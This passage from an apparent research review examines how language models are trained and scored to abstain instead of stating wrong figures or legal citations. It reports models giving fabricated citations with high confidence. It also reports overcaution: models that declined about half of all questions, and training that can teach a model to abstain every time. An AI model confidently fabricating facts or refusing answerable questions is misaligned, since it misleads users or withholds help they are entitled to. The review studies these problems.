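| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Examples of "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

With the three-way score, Llama's rate of right answers fell by about one point, and its wrong answers fell by more than half. Qwen lost more right answers, almost a fifth of them. About four in ten of the answers that each model still gave were wrong, which is acceptable at a target of 50% but far too many for a reference work.

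#### Stating a confidence with each answer

Damani and colleagues let the model answer every question but trained it to state its confidence as well. Its reward is

a − (q − a)²

where a and q have the same meaning as in the Brier score. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

Using the Brier score in a reward like this prevents a model from getting a higher reward by giving a false answer with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p², so a likelier answer always gets a higher reward. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get an average reward of −0.19, while a false answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0.

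The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On other kinds of question, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46, which still leaves an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

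#### Putting the target in the prompt

An earlier attempt to train one model for every confidence target failed because the model behaved the same whatever target the prompt gave. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to a routine step in the training software. The software takes the scores of several answers to one question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and two are abstentions, which score 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the scores −1, −1, 0 and 0 become −1, −1, 1 and 1. If it loses 9 points, the scores −9, −9, 0 and 0 become the same four numbers.

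The researchers left out the division. They also gradually reduced the rewards and penalties for high targets during training, because the loss grows without limit as the target nears 100% and would otherwise dominate everything else. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with four billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

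These averages cover eight tests, several of them in mathematics or science. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the average shortfall from the target was 38.1 percentage points, compared with 38.9 after ordinary training. The model abstained more often, which halved its net loss under the scoring rule, but the answers it gave were almost as unreliable as before. Obscure statistics are probably more like these questions than like mathematics problems, so the averages may overstate how well the training works for them.

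The most impressive result also comes from mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced wrong answers on competition problems from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. A model can detect that a calculation isn't working out, but it has no such check for a half-remembered percentage. The researchers also found that, with simpler rewards, a model can learn to abstain every time if abstaining is rewarded too much early in training, when right answers are rare. It then gets almost no signal to start answering again.

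### Current tests that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the scoring rule with a confidence target of 50%. A model wrote the test's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in six fields, including health and law, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026). The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much a wrong answer lowers the score. When the test appeared in late 2025, all but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions.

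Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the 2026 version, got 79% right and about 12% wrong. If the test deducted 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A model told about the higher penalty might abstain more often and avoid that score, but a test with a single, unstated penalty can't show whether it would.

### Legal citations with an option to decline

Article numbers in a law, like statistics, are short, exact and easy to get wrong. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models 120 questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart, each in English and Arabic. The instructions always allowed the model to reply that no such article existed or that it was unsure.

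When asked only which article covered a subject, the models were right 94 to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but 60 to 77% of their answers for the Saudi law cited a wrong article. The language of the question made little difference. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of fabricated citations, so a user who trusted only confident answers would have accepted nearly all the fabricated citations.

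The models correctly declined 89% of the questions with no right answer about the GDPR, but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. Six of nine answers about deadlines gave a real deadline but cited an article of the Saudi law, when the deadlines appear only in separate regulations. Two of four answers described the contents of an article that the government had repealed.

The wrong citations were also hard to spot. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of them were within three articles of the correct one. The models often repeated the same few numbers, including Article 13, which they cited wrongly 12 times. Most of these citations look invented, though a few could have come from older texts about the law.

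Usage limits stopped the study at 372 of 720 planned answers, only 55 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alrajeh didn't test the best models available to paying users. But the gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance. Telling a model in the prompt that it may abstain evidently does little when it remains confident about subjects it hardly knows.

### Whether users want a guess

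Developers may worry that users prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", though the evidence for such a preference is indirect. Raters in Google's DataGemma test preferred answers with retrieved figures, but they never had to choose between a figure and an answer of "I don't know".

Abstaining can reduce errors, but models that do it too often become less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, the older models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects well. Llama abstained more often and was wrong on 30% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions, which the paper describes as a severe limit on their usefulness. It recommends that models tell users where to find an answer when they decline to give one. For a statistic, a model could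 name the agency that publishes it. If asked how many thoughts people have in a day, it could explain that 60,000 is a common claim with no known measurement behind it.

Targets in the prompt could also satisfy users who want a guess. With the target at zero, the smaller model that He and colleagues trained got 57.4% of questions right, almost the same as the 58.2% after ordinary training. The same model could therefore give a student a rough guess and a journalist only high-confidence figures. Few users would set a target themselves, so most would get the level of caution the developer chose.

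### High confidence in a false figure

Abstention training teaches a model to withhold figures it is unsure of, but a model can be very sure of an unsourced figure that it learned from its training text. If 90% of the training text on the subject says that people have 60,000 thoughts a day, a model may be 90% confident in that figure. It would then give the figure even if it had been trained to answer only when more than 75% confident.

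Training scores could change that confidence, but only if the answer key is right. If the correct answer in the key is that nobody has measured the quantity, the model loses 3 points each time it answers 60,000 and will eventually learn to stop giving that figure. If the key's writer took 60,000 from the same websites, training rewards the false figure. Someone has to check where each statistic came from before putting it in a training question.

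*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that confident errors resist this kind of training. The researchers identified wrong answers in which a model was more confident than in its average right answer. These made up about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on trivia questions when confidence was measured by token probabilities. After the researchers trained models to replace wrong answers with "I don't know", the models still declined less often on the confident errors than on other errors.

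Researchers also trained models on false information about fictional subjects. When the false answers agreed with one another, confident errors increased quickly as the share of false text grew. Scattered false answers had a weaker effect. The 80% biodiversity claim is an example of false answers that agree.

In the same study, retrieval reduced confident errors and other errors about equally. For Llama, the reductions were 65% and 68%. But the test questions were trivia, for which good sources exist. A search for the share of biodiversity on Indigenous lands could well return the same false claim.

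Some training methods can reinforce an unsourced figure that a model has already learned. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained models without an answer key. They taught each model to say "I'm not sure" when its token probabilities were low, and trained it on its own answer when the probabilities were high. A model that was confident that people have 60,000 thoughts a day would therefore have received more training on that figure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model answered only 38% of questions after training. The other five models answered between 8% and 28%.

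The paper also reports that 36% of all questions received confident wrong answers that the method could not flag. That figure must come from a less cautious setting, because at the settings described above no model could have been wrong on more than about 7% of all questions. Using an answer key to choose when the model should abstain did not detectably change the error rate.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, researchers trained models to say "I don't know" when asked about people they had never read about. The stronger the link in the training text between surnames and details such as birthplace, the less often the models declined to answer. Models with a billion parameters were no better at declining than models with 100 million. Abstention training could likewise fail to stop a model from inventing a statistic that fits a pattern in its training text.

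The model's confidence therefore matters directly, and a figure's origin matters because it affects that confidence. Training should remove scattered guesses most easily. It will be less effective against figures that many documents repeat and guesses that follow a strong pattern.

Developers could add training questions about statistics known to have no source, with "nobody has measured this" as the right answer. The fact-checking experiment by Raza and colleagues suggests that some of the benefit would carry over to claims outside the training set. This training could also make a model less confident in well-measured figures, so a test would have to include both unsourced and well-measured ones.

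Xu and colleagues came close to directly testing inherited figures, but they planted false answers in one experiment and trained models to abstain in another. A researcher could combine the two by planting some figures in one document and others in many documents that agree, keeping a third group out of the training data, and then training the model to abstain. The share of each group that the model still stated would show how much harder inherited figures are to remove than figures the model made up.
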